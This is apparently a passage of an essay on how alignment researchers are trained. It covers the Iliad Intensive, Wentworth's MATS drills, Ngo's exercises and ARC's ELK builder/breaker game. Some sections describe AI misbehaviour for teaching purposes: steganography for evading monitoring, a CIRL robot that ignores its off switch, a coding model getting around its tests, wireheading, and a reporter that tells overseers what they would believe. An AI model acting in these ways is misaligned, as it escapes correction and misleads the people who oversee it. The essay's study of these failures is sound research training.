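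Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released the April curriculum in May as *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, partly so that people could study it alone. About 20 contributors wrote lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions. The organisers had planned 20 modules, one for each day. The published set has 19 taught modules and one on prerequisites, in five clusters: alignment, learning, interpretability and abstraction, agency, and the limits of safety guarantees.

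The learning cluster starts with three obstacles that any learner faces, which the message filter can illustrate. One of the candidate rules has to be right (approximation), the examples have to separate it from the others (generalisation), and the learner has to find it in a reasonable time (optimisation). Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones, overcomes the first two obstacles but fails completely at the third. The next day's module covers why neural networks seem to overcome all three, although classical theory predicted they would not.

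On the reinforcement learning day, participants could either program small simulated worlds or prove theorems, including the Bellman equations, which express the value of a situation in terms of the situations that may follow it. Suppose a machine earns 1 each day it works and has a 50% chance of breaking for good overnight, and that a reward tomorrow is worth 0.9 of the same reward today. Its value V is today's 1 plus 0.9 × 0.5 × V, so V = 1/0.55, or about 1.82. Starting from a guess of 0 and applying the equation repeatedly gives 1, then 1.45, then 1.65. Each step multiplies the error by 0.45, which makes this another case of Banach's fixed point theorem, with q = 0.45.

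The agency cluster spends one day on agent foundations. The module includes Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle, logical induction, two decision theories and the thermodynamics of optimisation. It lists coherence arguments first. These are meant to show that a capable agent will act as if it were maximising a single numerical score, or utility. The course materials give the basic argument.

1. An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It holds C.
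2. It pays a dollar to exchange C for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C.
3. It now holds C again and is three dollars poorer, although it preferred what it got at every step.
4. No utility function fits these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

According to the materials, any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function. A reader who had written against this inference objected in the comments that the argument shows circular preferences lead to losses but does not rule out incomplete preferences.

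Suppose an agent prefers A plus a dollar to A alone, and has no preference between either of these and B. It might trade A plus a dollar for B, then B for A, and lose a dollar. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up, so after giving up A plus a dollar, it will refuse A. With this rule, no sequence of trades leaves it with something worse than it could have kept. Yet no utility function fits its preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A plus a dollar.

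The objection matters because one proposal for building AI systems that don't resist being switched off relies on such gaps in the system's preferences. Another commenter accepted the point but thought that most real tasks come with a complete ranking of outcomes anyway, such as more profit being better than less, and wanted to see an agent with gaps in its preferences do such tasks well. A student who works only from the exercise's published solution would miss this dispute, and conceptual researchers have to be able to find unstated assumptions like the one at issue here.

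Some of the proofs in the last cluster are short enough to reconstruct, including one about steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text, which AI systems might use to evade monitoring. Suppose a sender hides one of eight equally likely messages, and the text gives an observer no clue about which. Then all eight must be possible readings of the text. The receiver shares a secret key with the sender, and each possible key gives only one reading, so there must be at least eight possible keys. In general, perfect hiding requires a key with at least as much randomness as the message.

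According to the organisers, most participants liked the course and would recommend it. The organisers also said that the teaching sometimes fell short of what they wanted and that the choice of topics did not convince everyone. Students seemed to enjoy exercises, coding, and having a variety of activities in one day. The organiser of a later Dovetail fellowship put the materials on its reading list and said that people there liked them very much. This evidence concerns satisfaction and does not measure what participants learned to do.

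Iliad originally planned an Intensive every second month. *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* set out a three-week version in Berkeley in August and four-week courses in September, October and November, alternating between London and Berkeley. It gives applicants' "estimated mathematical strength" as the basis for selection. The organisers had told one applicant, who had taken courses in calculus and probability and studied some linear algebra and real analysis independently, that this background would probably have been enough in April. They expected competition to increase and said that cohorts might grow to 30 or more.

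### Who chooses the questions

The 2025 course's organisers and the infra-Bayesian sheet's author agree that people learn mathematics well enough to use it by solving problems. Iliad's designers also rely heavily on problems, but they chose to cover more topics in less depth. Someone who spends one day on agent foundations may later recognise when Löb's theorem is relevant, while someone who has worked through a whole sheet on one theorem is more likely to be able to prove something new with it. Wentworth and Soares also chose differently between breadth and depth in their reading lists, and nobody has compared the results.

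The courses also differ in who can check a student's proofs. Participants in the 2025 course could bring a proof to the weekly discussion, and those at the Intensive could ask a lecturer the same day. Someone working through the infra-Bayesian sheet alone has to suspect a mistake first, and then rely on strangers in a comment section to confirm it.

Students in all of these courses work on tasks set by the teachers, unlike in AFFINE, a seminar that requires no finished work. According to their organisers' descriptions, none of the courses requires students to pose their own research question. The Intensive comes closest on its day about computational mechanics, the study of what a system must keep track of to predict a random process as well as possible. Participants design their own random processes, look at evidence on how neural networks represent such processes internally, and suggest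 how the networks might do this, but the teachers still choose the subject and the kind of answer.

Iliad leaves original research to a separate three-month fellowship with mentors, and doing well in the Intensive can help a student get in. But the fellowship is mainly for people who have a doctorate, are working towards one, or have equivalent research experience. Many of them will already have had to choose a research question elsewhere.

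## Drills for applying concepts and making vague ideas precise

Someone who can prove Banach's fixed-point theorem may still fail to recognise a contraction in a problem that looks nothing like the ones in their course. John Wentworth treats this recognition as a skill that people can practise by itself, along with other small habits of thought. He has designed drills for several of these habits, and many of the drills take an hour or less.

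The drills fit Wentworth's guess, in *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* (2022), that experts often do a task well because they keep track of some extra piece of information while doing it. A programmer, for example, may keep a rough estimate of how long the code will take to run. The physicist Richard Feynman said that when mathematicians explained a theorem to him, he pictured an object and altered it to fit each condition they added. If the theorem was false of his object, he told them so. Similarly, if someone claims that a sequence of increasing numbers must eventually pass any limit, a listener who has 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on in mind will object that these numbers never pass 1.

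The mathematicians could hear Feynman's objection but could not see the picture he had in mind. Wentworth therefore advises students to ask experts what they are tracking, then practise tracking it themselves. He says he is exploring this hypothesis, not proving it, and suspects the habit is harder for people who already need all their concentration for the task. A commenter on *What Are You Tracking in Your Head* agreed that hidden skills probably rely on such tracking, but doubted that asking is enough to uncover it. The commenter tracks the region a slipping knife might reach, and had noticed doing so mostly because they sometimes saw other people fail to.

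### Three unfamiliar examples

The *Framing Practicum* (2021) has eleven exercises, each on one concept, such as incentives, comparative advantage or stable equilibrium. Each exercise opens with a simple case, which for stable equilibrium is a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push. Wentworth then lists signs that the concept applies, such as something staying suspiciously steady despite a lot of short-term disturbance, and gives the questions that the concept suggests. If you care where the marble will be in the long run, you can ignore small pushes and ask what would tip the bowl or knock the marble out of it.

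The challenge is to think of three examples of a stable equilibrium that don't resemble any you have seen before. They don't have to be useful or even correct. Participants post their answers in the comments, where Wentworth promised to upvote every complete answer and remove unkind replies so that people would feel free to fail in public. In a follow-up exercise, participants say which factors could change each equilibrium and which have only a passing effect. He expects the whole thing to take at most 15 to 30 minutes.

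One reader's first example was the number of houses on fire in a city, which is usually close to zero because firefighters bring it back down when it rises. To answer the follow-up questions, suppose that two fires start each day on average and each burns for six hours, so on average half a house is on fire at any moment. If an arsonist sets ten extra fires one night, the number jumps but returns to normal within hours. The long-run average depends on how often fires start and how long they burn. If the fire service takes twice as long to put each one out, the average doubles to one house. If a fire spreads faster than the crews can work, the number keeps rising instead of returning to normal, like a marble leaving the bowl.

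The same reader's second example was a very heavy rock, whose weight tends not to change. Someone replied that the rock's weight returns to normal only after an increase, because mud that sticks to it will eventually fall off, but a piece that breaks off will not grow back. They suggested a car as an example whose weight might return to normal after both increases and decreases, because its owner replaces worn parts and burnt fuel.

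*MATS Models* (2022) is Wentworth's account of how he trained participants that summer in MATS, a mentored research programme in AI alignment. He gives two reasons to expect these exercises to help. He hopes that looking for new cases builds a mental template for recognising where a concept applies. People who look for examples unlike the familiar ones also reach borderline cases, such as the rock, where they can find out which parts of the concept are essential. The exercise also adjusts to the learner, he adds, because someone who has already seen many examples has to look further for new ones. One participant had to avoid physics and markets altogether to feel that they were finding examples rather than remembering them.

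A reader later wrote an exercise for the *Framing Practicum* on semistable equilibria, which attract a system from one side and repel it on the other. The first example was two drivers racing toward a cliff, one of whom stops short of the edge while the other goes over. Another reader suggested a meteor, which either burns up in the atmosphere or reaches the ground, but conceded that this was not exactly right, because nothing repels the meteor that gets through. Wentworth awarded the exercise's author $40 and said he would have added $10 for a better name and a formal definition that fit the examples better.

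His objection came from differential equations. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate x². If it starts below 0, it rises toward 0 and slows down as it approaches. If it starts above 0, it rises ever faster, so 0 is a semistable equilibrium. If the rate is changed very slightly to x² + 0.01, it is never zero, so x passes 0 without stopping and there is no equilibrium. If the rate is instead x² − 0.01, there are two equilibria, a stable one at −0.1 and an unstable one at 0.1. Since no real system is tuned perfectly, true semistable equilibria should almost never occur. Another reader came close to the same conclusion in a different way, suggesting that a realistic case would have a stable point with an unstable point just beyond it, as in a neutron star that holds its size until something compresses it enough to form a black hole.

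Wentworth thinks framing exercises on every relevant concept could probably provide 80% of the value of extensive technical knowledge, though someone would first have to study all the subjects the long way to write the exercises. The exchange about semistable equilibria is some evidence against this. The readers had produced plenty of lively examples, but Wentworth saw what was wrong with the concept because he knew the equations.

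It is also unclear whether the exercises train participants to recognize when a concept applies. Participants start with the name of a concept and search for situations that fit it. Researchers instead start with a situation, and nobody tells them which concept to use. Practice at finding a stable equilibrium when asked for one may not help much with noticing one unprompted. Psychologists have studied this question in experiments on analogy.

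### Short drills and their feedback

In the summer of 2022, Wentworth's MATS participants began their three-month programme with three weeks of training. Late that year, he ran an extended version online for the next group, with workshops four days a week for six weeks. A participant named Rohan described the workshops day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. Both groups also worked through lists of alignment proposals and their failures, and held workshops on writing.

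In one drill, participants start with a blank document and write down everything they can think of about the systems that selection processes, such as natural selection and gradient descent, tend to produce in complex environments. Wentworth, who based the drill on a similar exercise that Nate Soares recommended, tells them to include hunches, possible experiments and where each idea came from. He also tells them to work fast, not to worry about mistakes, and not to connect everything to solving alignment. For example, a participant might note that bodies have separate organs and good software has separate modules, perhaps because one part can then change without breaking the others, and propose checking whether neural networks develop the same structure. The exercise provides no feedback and is mainly meant to supply ideas for the other drills. Rohan spent about an hour on a version about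 alignment or agency, called it a great exercise and wished it had been longer.

In the prototypical examples drill, participants read the abstract of a technical paper from a field they do not know. After each sentence, they pause and describe a concrete example of what they think it means, guessing at unfamiliar terms instead of looking them up. A partner complains whenever the example is too vague. For a sentence about a classifier that remains accurate on unfamiliar data, "a network that sees new images" is too vague. A much better example is a network trained on photographs of cows in fields that then has to recognise a cow on a beach. Wentworth reports that almost everyone is too polite as the partner. The partner can tell whether an example is concrete, but may not know whether it is correct if the field is also unfamiliar to them.

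Mathematics makes correctness easier to check. Rohan's group began with Brouwer's theorem for a disk. They had to think of continuous functions from the disk to itself and find a fixed point of each. A quarter turn fixes only the centre. Moving every point halfway toward a chosen point on the rim fixes that point, and reflecting the disk left to right fixes its whole vertical diameter. The quarter turn also shows why the theorem excludes shapes with holes, because it has no fixed point if you remove the middle of the disk to leave a ring.

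In the existing evidence drill, participants pick a claim and ask what they would already expect to see in the world if it were true. Wentworth reasons that people have usually collected a lot of relevant evidence before anyone runs an experiment. In the late 2022 version, participants looked for the closest real-world analogy to an alignment strategy. For debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge, the analogy was a jury trial. Wentworth took juries' frequent errors as a bad sign for debate. Rohan was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best defence first. A defender might reply that some jury errors come from false testimony about events nobody can check, and that a debate about a mathematical proof would not have this problem. The feedback comes from real-world evidence, but participants still have to judge how much the analogy is worth. Rohan struggled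 to find good analogies for some proposals, and learned little without one.

At least one researcher has adopted the advice this drill teaches. *A Compositional Philosophy of Science for Agent Foundations* (2026) cites *MATS Models* for the practice of running quick tests of an idea before laborious ones. Its author starts with thought experiments and existing evidence, and only then builds simulations. This doesn't show that the drill made anyone better at following the advice.

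In the fast experiment design drill, Wentworth asks participants to find quick ways to probe an idea experimentally, but discourages them from testing a single hypothesis. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining theories, so it would take about twenty answers to pick one theory out of a million. He prefers experiments that provide a new way of looking at a system, such as computing the singular values of a matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose a researcher suspects that part of a neural network passes on only one independent piece of information. Singular values of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 would support this. Values of 10, 9 and 0.1 would refute it, but would also show that two pieces are passed on, which a simple test of the hypothesis would have missed. Feedback on this drill came largely from Wentworth himself,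 and he admits that it probably needs more work before other people can run it without him.

Runtime estimates get much firmer feedback. Participants read through a program, estimate how long it and each of its main parts will take, assuming the computer performs a billion cycles per second, and then run it. For example, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way produces a million entries, each of which needs a thousand multiplications, so the total is a billion multiplications, or about one second at one per cycle. A well-optimised library is far faster because it does many multiplications in each cycle, while a simple loop in Python may take a minute or more. A wrong estimate therefore shows learners something about the machine that they were not keeping track of.

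In another exercise of this kind, from the late 2022 programme, Wentworth set up a curved toy-car track on a table, and small groups had to work out where to put a cup on the floor so that a ball released at the top would land in it. They could ask for measurements, and the aim was to succeed on the first try. Suppose the ball drops 20 cm along the track, leaves it horizontally, and then falls 80 cm to the floor. If it slid without friction, it would land 80 cm from the end of the track. But a rolling ball uses some of its energy to spin, which reduces the distance to about 68 cm for a solid ball. A group that assumed frictionless sliding would therefore miss the cup even if its calculations were correct.

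Unfortunately, the drills with the clearest feedback are also the least like conceptual research. Running a program can show within seconds that an estimate of its running time was wrong, but there is no comparable test for an entry in the giant text file.

### From a party to a conjecture

Wentworth's conjecture workshop is the drill closest to deconfusion. One person in a pair starts with an intuitive argument and tries to turn it into a mathematical conjecture. The other, the facilitator, draws out and clarifies the idea without adding to it. Wentworth gives five loose steps and illustrates most of them with the problem of planning a party.

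The conjecturer begins with a concrete story. A host wants ten people in the same room on a particular night. If each person had 20 ways to spend the evening, there would be 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion, and the host is trying to bring about one of them. At this point, the facilitator asks for a physical example whenever the conjecturer says anything abstract.

The next step is to make a concrete claim about the story, that everyone will get to the party only if the host's actions are consistent with each other and with the goal. If half the calendar invitations give a different time or place, the party fails. The facilitator keeps asking for physical examples, for instance by asking what it means physically for two invitations to be consistent.

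The third step is to state the claim generally. In Wentworth's version, a system that steers part of the world into a small set of possible states needs its actions to "point in the same direction". The facilitator has the conjecturer repeat this slowly several times, names each important thing in it, and asks what kind of thing each one is. A "small set of possible states" is a set, and an "action" is something the host chooses. It is much less clear what kind of thing a "direction" is, so the conjecturer knows to make that word more precise.

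The conjecturer then tries to write the claim formally. In Wentworth's attempt, many of the host's actions must choose an outcome in the upper nth percentile of E[log P′[X]]. Here X is the resulting state of the world, P′[X] is its probability among states in which the party succeeds, and E averages over the ways an action might turn out. An action therefore scores well if it tends to lead to states typical of successful parties. The facilitator asks what can vary (the degrees of freedom). If something can vary in the story but not in the formal statement, a more general statement may be possible. If anything is still vague, the pair go back to the first step.

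The last step, which Wentworth calls wiggling, checks the same thing by imagining changes to a prototypical example. He compares it to picturing a geometry diagram in motion to see which parts can move. The facilitator asks what can and cannot vary in the example, and whether the conjecture matches, but leaves the conjecturer to answer.

A simplified party shows how this can expose a mistake. Suppose there are ten guests and two possible nights, and let X be the night on a single guest's invitation. If 90% of successful parties are on Saturday, a Saturday invitation scores log 0.9, or about −0.1, and a Sunday invitation scores log 0.1, or about −2.3. Picking the higher score for each guest correctly produces ten matching invitations. But if we wiggle the example so that successful parties are equally common on both nights, every invitation scores log 0.5, and five invitations for each night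 score as well as ten for the same night. The mistake is that the formula lets each invitation change separately, while in the story the host can move the party to another night only by changing all the invitations together.

One repair is to let X be all ten nights at once. Ten Saturdays and ten Sundays then each have probability 1/2 among successful parties. Any mixture of the two days has probability 0 and a score of minus infinity, so the formula now rules out mixed invitations.

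The formula only defines what it means for actions to point the same way, so the host still has no conjecture. Wentworth noticed a similar problem in the late 2022 group. Commenting on Rohan's account, he wrote that a conjecture usually needs one set of properties to assume and another to derive from them, and that many participants had formalized a concept without claiming that anything followed. He thought this was the only workshop he had run badly, apart from giving people too little time in general. Earlier groups, whom he had selected differently, had needed different things from it.

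For the simplified party, one could assume that the host chooses the night on each invitation independently, possibly at random, and that all ten match with probability at least 0.9. It follows that every invitation names the same night with probability at least 0.9. To see why, suppose one invitation says Saturday with a probability strictly between 0.1 and 0.9. Whatever the other nine say, it will match them less than 90% of the time. So each invitation must strongly favour one of the nights. If two invitations favoured different nights, they would match each other at most 18% of the time, so all ten must favour the same one. This is a modest result, but it has an assumption, a conclusion and a proof, and someone could now ask whether it still holds when the choices are not independent. (It does not, because a host could flip one coin and write the same night on every invitation.)

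### Why the facilitator must not steer

Programmers sometimes explain a bug to a rubber duck on their desk and find the mistake while explaining it. Wentworth's earlier post *How to Play a Support Role in Research Conversations* describes the facilitator as an upgraded duck. The facilitator tries to copy the picture in the partner's head, so the partner has to fill in missing details. Besides asking for an example, the facilitator can ask for two or three that are as different as possible, or for a case where the idea would not apply. Repeating the idea back and asking what is missing is also useful.

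The listener may be tempted to equate the idea with a known theorem, which can leave the pair with a clear mathematical problem that isn't the one the conjecturer had in mind. For example, someone listening to the party story might recognise a coordination game, in which players do well only if their choices match, and start working out its Nash equilibria. But in that game, ten people make their own choices, whereas the story was about what one host has to do to control an outcome.

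Wentworth thinks this happens easily because vague ideas are fragile, and it is easier to hold on to a finished theorem than to find the right form for a hunch. The theorem may also lack what made the hunch promising. The conjecturer expects the hunch to apply in other situations, often for reasons they can't yet put into words, and those reasons may not carry over to the theorem. Wentworth advises the facilitator to write the theorem down and bring it up later. He also advises against trying to prove or test anything during the conversation, because this tends to fix the idea in its current form.

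The rule has exceptions, because a conjecturer with a firm grasp of the idea can learn something from explaining why a suggestion is wrong. For example, the facilitator might say that they are imagining a set of vectors and ask how this differs from the conjecturer's picture. A conjecturer with a weaker grasp may just adopt the vectors, so Wentworth recommends making such suggestions sparingly.

One reader said that both people should agree on the format beforehand, since a person who wants new ideas will be disappointed to hear their own repeated back. Another enjoys building on other people's thoughts and feels slow and sidelined when holding back. A facilitator who doesn't argue about whether an idea is right can help make it precise, but a precise idea may still be false, so someone has to look for a proof or a counterexample afterwards.

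### A team of three

Wentworth's summer 2022 participants worked in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator". The distillitator combines facilitation with distillation, which means rewriting difficult research to make it shorter and easier to understand. The name comes from Eli Tyre, who had in mind people who could both distil research and help two people identify the point their disagreement depends on. Wentworth thinks these tasks use the same skill. A facilitator asks questions to form an accurate picture of someone else's idea, and the answers help a writer give readers that picture.

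He pairs a theorist with an experimentalist because each makes the other's work more efficient. The theorist has too many possible theories to find a good one by thought alone, and the experimentalist needs a theory to choose among more experiments than anyone could run. His historical example is the transistor, whose inventors noticed odd behaviour in semiconductors, devised a theory to explain it, built a device based on the theory, and then had to explain why the device didn't behave as predicted.

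The facilitator mainly helps the theorist. Wentworth credits Soares with the claim that turning a vague concept into a rigorous proof involves at most two people, the second acting as facilitator, though he had not asked whether Soares would endorse his description. He also finds theorists the hardest of the three to recruit, because promising ones are usually bad at explaining their ideas. A good facilitator improves the team's chance of getting those ideas into a form the experimentalist can use.

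Everyone should do some of the work of every role, but each person is responsible for making sure that their own role's work gets done when nobody else is doing it. Wentworth settled on three people because he thinks that in a larger group someone is always watching passively unless the work splits into separate parts. It is also very hard to find one person who is good at theory, experiments and writing.

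### Whether the habits last

Wentworth writes in *MATS Models* that he has no idea how often people should repeat the workshops, or "whether the workshops install the skills in a lasting way at all". He reports that people found it very valuable to do each one once. He also thought that three weeks was far too short to produce researchers with skills like his own. He estimated that this would take more like a year, with most of the extra time spent on technical study and serious attempts to solve famous hard problems.

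Rohan's account is more detailed, but it also describes impressions rather than measured improvement. He was enthusiastic about an exercise in which groups of two or three had about ten minutes to define an agent's boundary mathematically. The groups compared their answers, chose one definition, and tried to make it more precise or find mistakes in it. They later asked what would go wrong if someone relied on it heavily. Nobody thought they had found the right definition, but Rohan had never tried anything like it and was surprised by how manageable it felt.

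The conjecture workshop excited him too, but he could not think of a suitable conjecture in time and used a statement that "didn't really make sense". He got little out of the experiment week because the exercises were too hard, and another participant remembered struggling with them too. Wentworth agreed that many of the exercises needed more time, and warned that people cannot tell from the descriptions which ones will help them, so they may have to try them all.

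Wentworth had already tried about half of the drills with one person. In *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021), he announced that he was training Aysajan, a business school academic with a doctorate in operations research, to work on problems that nobody yet understands. He deliberately set no measures of success, because he expected success to be obvious. When a reader asked for an update in September 2022, he did not claim obvious success. The plan had been to practise on hard problems outside alignment, but he didn't think that practice ever properly got going.

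Wentworth let Aysajan choose his own problems, but thought in hindsight that he should have assigned them at first and left problem choice until later. He also started with framing exercises and only realised near the end how important prototypical examples were. He came to believe that people should practise these examples first because they make all later technical study more worthwhile, and the late 2022 programme covered them a week before framing. He also became convinced that about three people working together full-time in one room stay far more focused than people in other arrangements, given the same amount of his attention.

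## Exercises on the alignment problem itself

Most of Wentworth's drills would suit a physicist or an economist as well as an alignment researcher. Other exercises start with alignment questions small enough to attempt in an hour or a week. Their designers expect people to learn where alignment is hard by proposing solutions and seeing why they fail.

### Ngo's list

Richard Ngo thought it was hard to know where to start getting better at thinking about alignment. His *Alignment research exercises* (2022) lists a few dozen questions for people who know the basics. They cover reward learning, agency, reinforcement learning, neural networks, alignment theory, agent foundations, and evolution and economics, followed by a few miscellaneous tasks. Some questions have standard answers in machine learning and others are open research problems. Ngo rated their difficulty from one to three stars,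 but he had not tried to solve them all and warned that the ratings might be well off.

In a one-star exercise, the learner picks a bias in human decision-making, describes a case where it leads someone to choose badly, and writes an algorithm that infers what the person really wanted. A two-star question is why learning values from behaviour ever works, given that any behaviour is compatible with any values. For example, a man who keeps losing at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a good one who wants to lose. One of the three-star tasks is to enter a research contest.

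Ngo's ideal exercise is a problem that is easy to state, seems well-defined, leads somewhere interesting, and is hard to leave alone. His question about shoes comes close to this ideal. A thousand people each own a left shoe, 1,001 people each own a right shoe, and a pair sells for $10. The learner has to find the "core", which is the set of ways to divide the money so that no group could do better by trading only among themselves.

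Together, the owners can make $10,000. If any one right-shoe owner left, the others could still make $10,000, so they have no reason to pay that person anything. All 1,001 right-shoe owners therefore get nothing. Each left-shoe owner could leave with a right-shoe owner and make $10, so each must receive at least $10, which uses up the whole $10,000. Without the extra right shoe, there would be 1,000 of each kind, and any split of the $10 would be stable if every pair used the same one.

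Ngo was unsure of the value of some questions he included, and he tells people to keep asking, "is this actually useful? Why or why not?" Someone who has solved the shoe problem might say yes, because AI systems may one day bargain in coalitions, or no, because the answer assumes that every group can make and keep an agreement without difficulty.

### Why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is not enough

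One of the two-star exercises is to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) doesn't solve the alignment problem. In CIRL, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are, and has to infer them from what the person does. This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let the person switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks that a plan has a 75% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 25% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot instead proposes the plan and leaves the off switch within reach, a person who knows what they want will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. Proposing the plan is therefore worth 7.5 on average, so the robot defers.

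Later, the robot has learned more and is 99% sure that the plan is good. Going ahead is now worth 9.7. Deferring to a person who never makes a mistake is worth 9.9, but deferring to one who makes the wrong call one time in twenty is worth only about 9.4, so in that case the robot does better by ignoring the switch. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

It would do little harm if the robot had learned the right preferences. But a robot that assumes people always choose the actions that best serve their goals could watch a beginner lose fifty games of chess and conclude that the beginner likes losing. More games would only make it more certain. To prevent this, the designers have to give the robot a way of interpreting behaviour that eventually leads to the right preferences, which may be as hard as writing the preferences down. Ngo has made the same point,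 calling the robot's uncertainty a red herring. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about a dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and whose only uncertainty about human preferences is which colour that is.

Not everyone considers this a strong objection. Some researchers regard CIRL as a formal statement of the alignment problem rather than a solution, and one has found it very helpful to point to a precise mathematical object when discussing alignment with AI researchers.

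Ngo linked to an answer for this exercise, but one reader had "a great deal of difficulty" seeing its relevance. The reader said the answer made several assumptions about agents and utility functions, and could not see how they gave a reason to expect a CIRL agent to kill anyone. The reader argued instead that a CIRL agent can learn only what its human overseer can demonstrate or explain, which is unlikely to be enough for superhuman abilities, so nobody will train superintelligent systems this way. If the reader is right, the danger lies in whatever method people use instead, whereas fully updated deference is a danger in CIRL itself. A learner working alone could give either answer without knowing whether it was the one Ngo had in mind.

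A more recent style of exercise avoids this trouble by asking for much less. In Krakovna's *Classification quiz for alignment failures*, part of a set of exercises from Google DeepMind, learners classify examples of AI failures by asking whether the training data was wrong and whether the system is competently pursuing a goal. If both answers are yes, the failure is specification gaming, as when developers reward a coding model for getting around its tests. If the data was right but the system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, the failure is goal misgeneralization. If the system is not competent in the new situation, as when a walking robot falls over on ice, the failure is capability misgeneralization. Learners can also answer that there is not enough information. The quiz gives them practice in applying these distinctions, but Krakovna has already done the conceptual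 work of drawing them.

### Builders and breakers

A reader of Ngo's list suggested an exercise investigating the neurons of an unfamiliar kind of network. The reply was that learners would not know where to start or how much progress they were making. The reader pointed out that the list already included an equally broad task, producing a proposal for the Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that set the problem, had written a long report that takes newcomers through it as a game.

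The game has two roles. A builder proposes a way to train an AI system, and a breaker describes a case in which it would fail. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) play several rounds about an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out actions that lead to a video they judge to be good. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake picture of it. To predict that picture, the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions using what the predictor knows.

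The builder first proposes training the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the right answers, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones. The breaker then describes two reporters this training could produce. A direct translator reports what the predictor believes. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

| What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
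|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in place | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | Gone | Safe |

People can be sure of the answer only in cases like the top two, so the reporters get the same score in training. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistake.

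The builder revises the proposal so that a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and labels the results. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. A watcher who considers only 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the watcher now gives the wrong answer in training.

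The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a better watcher who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter gets every training case right, but it will still be fooled if the AI exploits a weakness that no person would think of. Further revisions give people AI assistance or have them adopt whatever beliefs best predict the videos. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's contest announcement, gradient descent may build kinds of understanding that people could not reach by scientific inquiry with similar computing resources.

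The breaker only has to show that a failure is possible and consistent, not that it is likely. The builder may ask for more details and argue that the breaker's story makes no sense. The breaker must also show that the AI understood the question and knowingly gave a plainly wrong answer. A plan to swap the diamond quickly for a fake would count, but a plan to replace its atoms one at a time over many years would not, because it is unclear whether the diamond is still the same one.

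Christiano gives practical reasons for working like this in *My research methodology*. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how it would behave in practice, so researchers can get through ideas faster. They can also use simple or extreme cases, because a method that is supposed to work in every case has to work in those too. The main attraction for a learner is that a counterexample gives a definite result within minutes, without an experiment or an expert's verdict. Failing to find one is much less informative, because the breaker may not have thought hard enough.

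Newcomers may also mistake a breaker's story for a forecast. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* uses the example of wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. A breaker may bring up wireheading only because a plan assumes that it won't happen, and a plan that relied on it happening would have the same weakness. But someone who has read a lot of alignment research could easily think researchers are confident that reinforcement learners will wirehead. The goal, according to the essay, is a plan with as few assumptions as possible, sound reasoning at each step, and a meaningful guarantee of safety at the end. One critic of this approach complained that it encourages people to keep taking speculative dangers for granted.

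*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* adapts the game for learners who have no training algorithm to propose. In the builder phase, they write a plausible story of how humanity avoids extinction or loss of control due to AI, which can include laws and treaties as well as technical methods. The story can be rough, because the details come in the breaker phase. Learners have to rely on their own understanding and put aside the thought that cleverer people disagree.

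The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the game as a public contest in January and February 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had listed so far.

Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal that the reporter should be continuous. ARC illustrates the idea with a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The thief raises the screen faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The thief's actions have barely changed since the previous attempt, but the human simulator's answer jumps from "gone" to "safe". The builder could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes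 very little. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" is a tiny change to a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also jump.

The submissions impressed ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to its researchers. Most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This suggests the game can lead people to the same ideas as specialists within a couple of months. However, some of the winners were not beginners. Krakovna won a prize with two co-authors. Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky, whom Christiano and colleagues had thanked for comments on the ELK report, also won prizes.

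### The game tree

In Wentworth's version of the game, which he used with both of his 2022 groups, participants list as many alignment strategies as they can think of, then how each one fails, how to patch the failure, how the patch fails, and so on. If a strategy depends on an assumption about the world, they also discuss the evidence for that assumption. He describes the result in *MATS Models* as a game tree, like the branching moves and replies in chess, with humanity playing against Nature.

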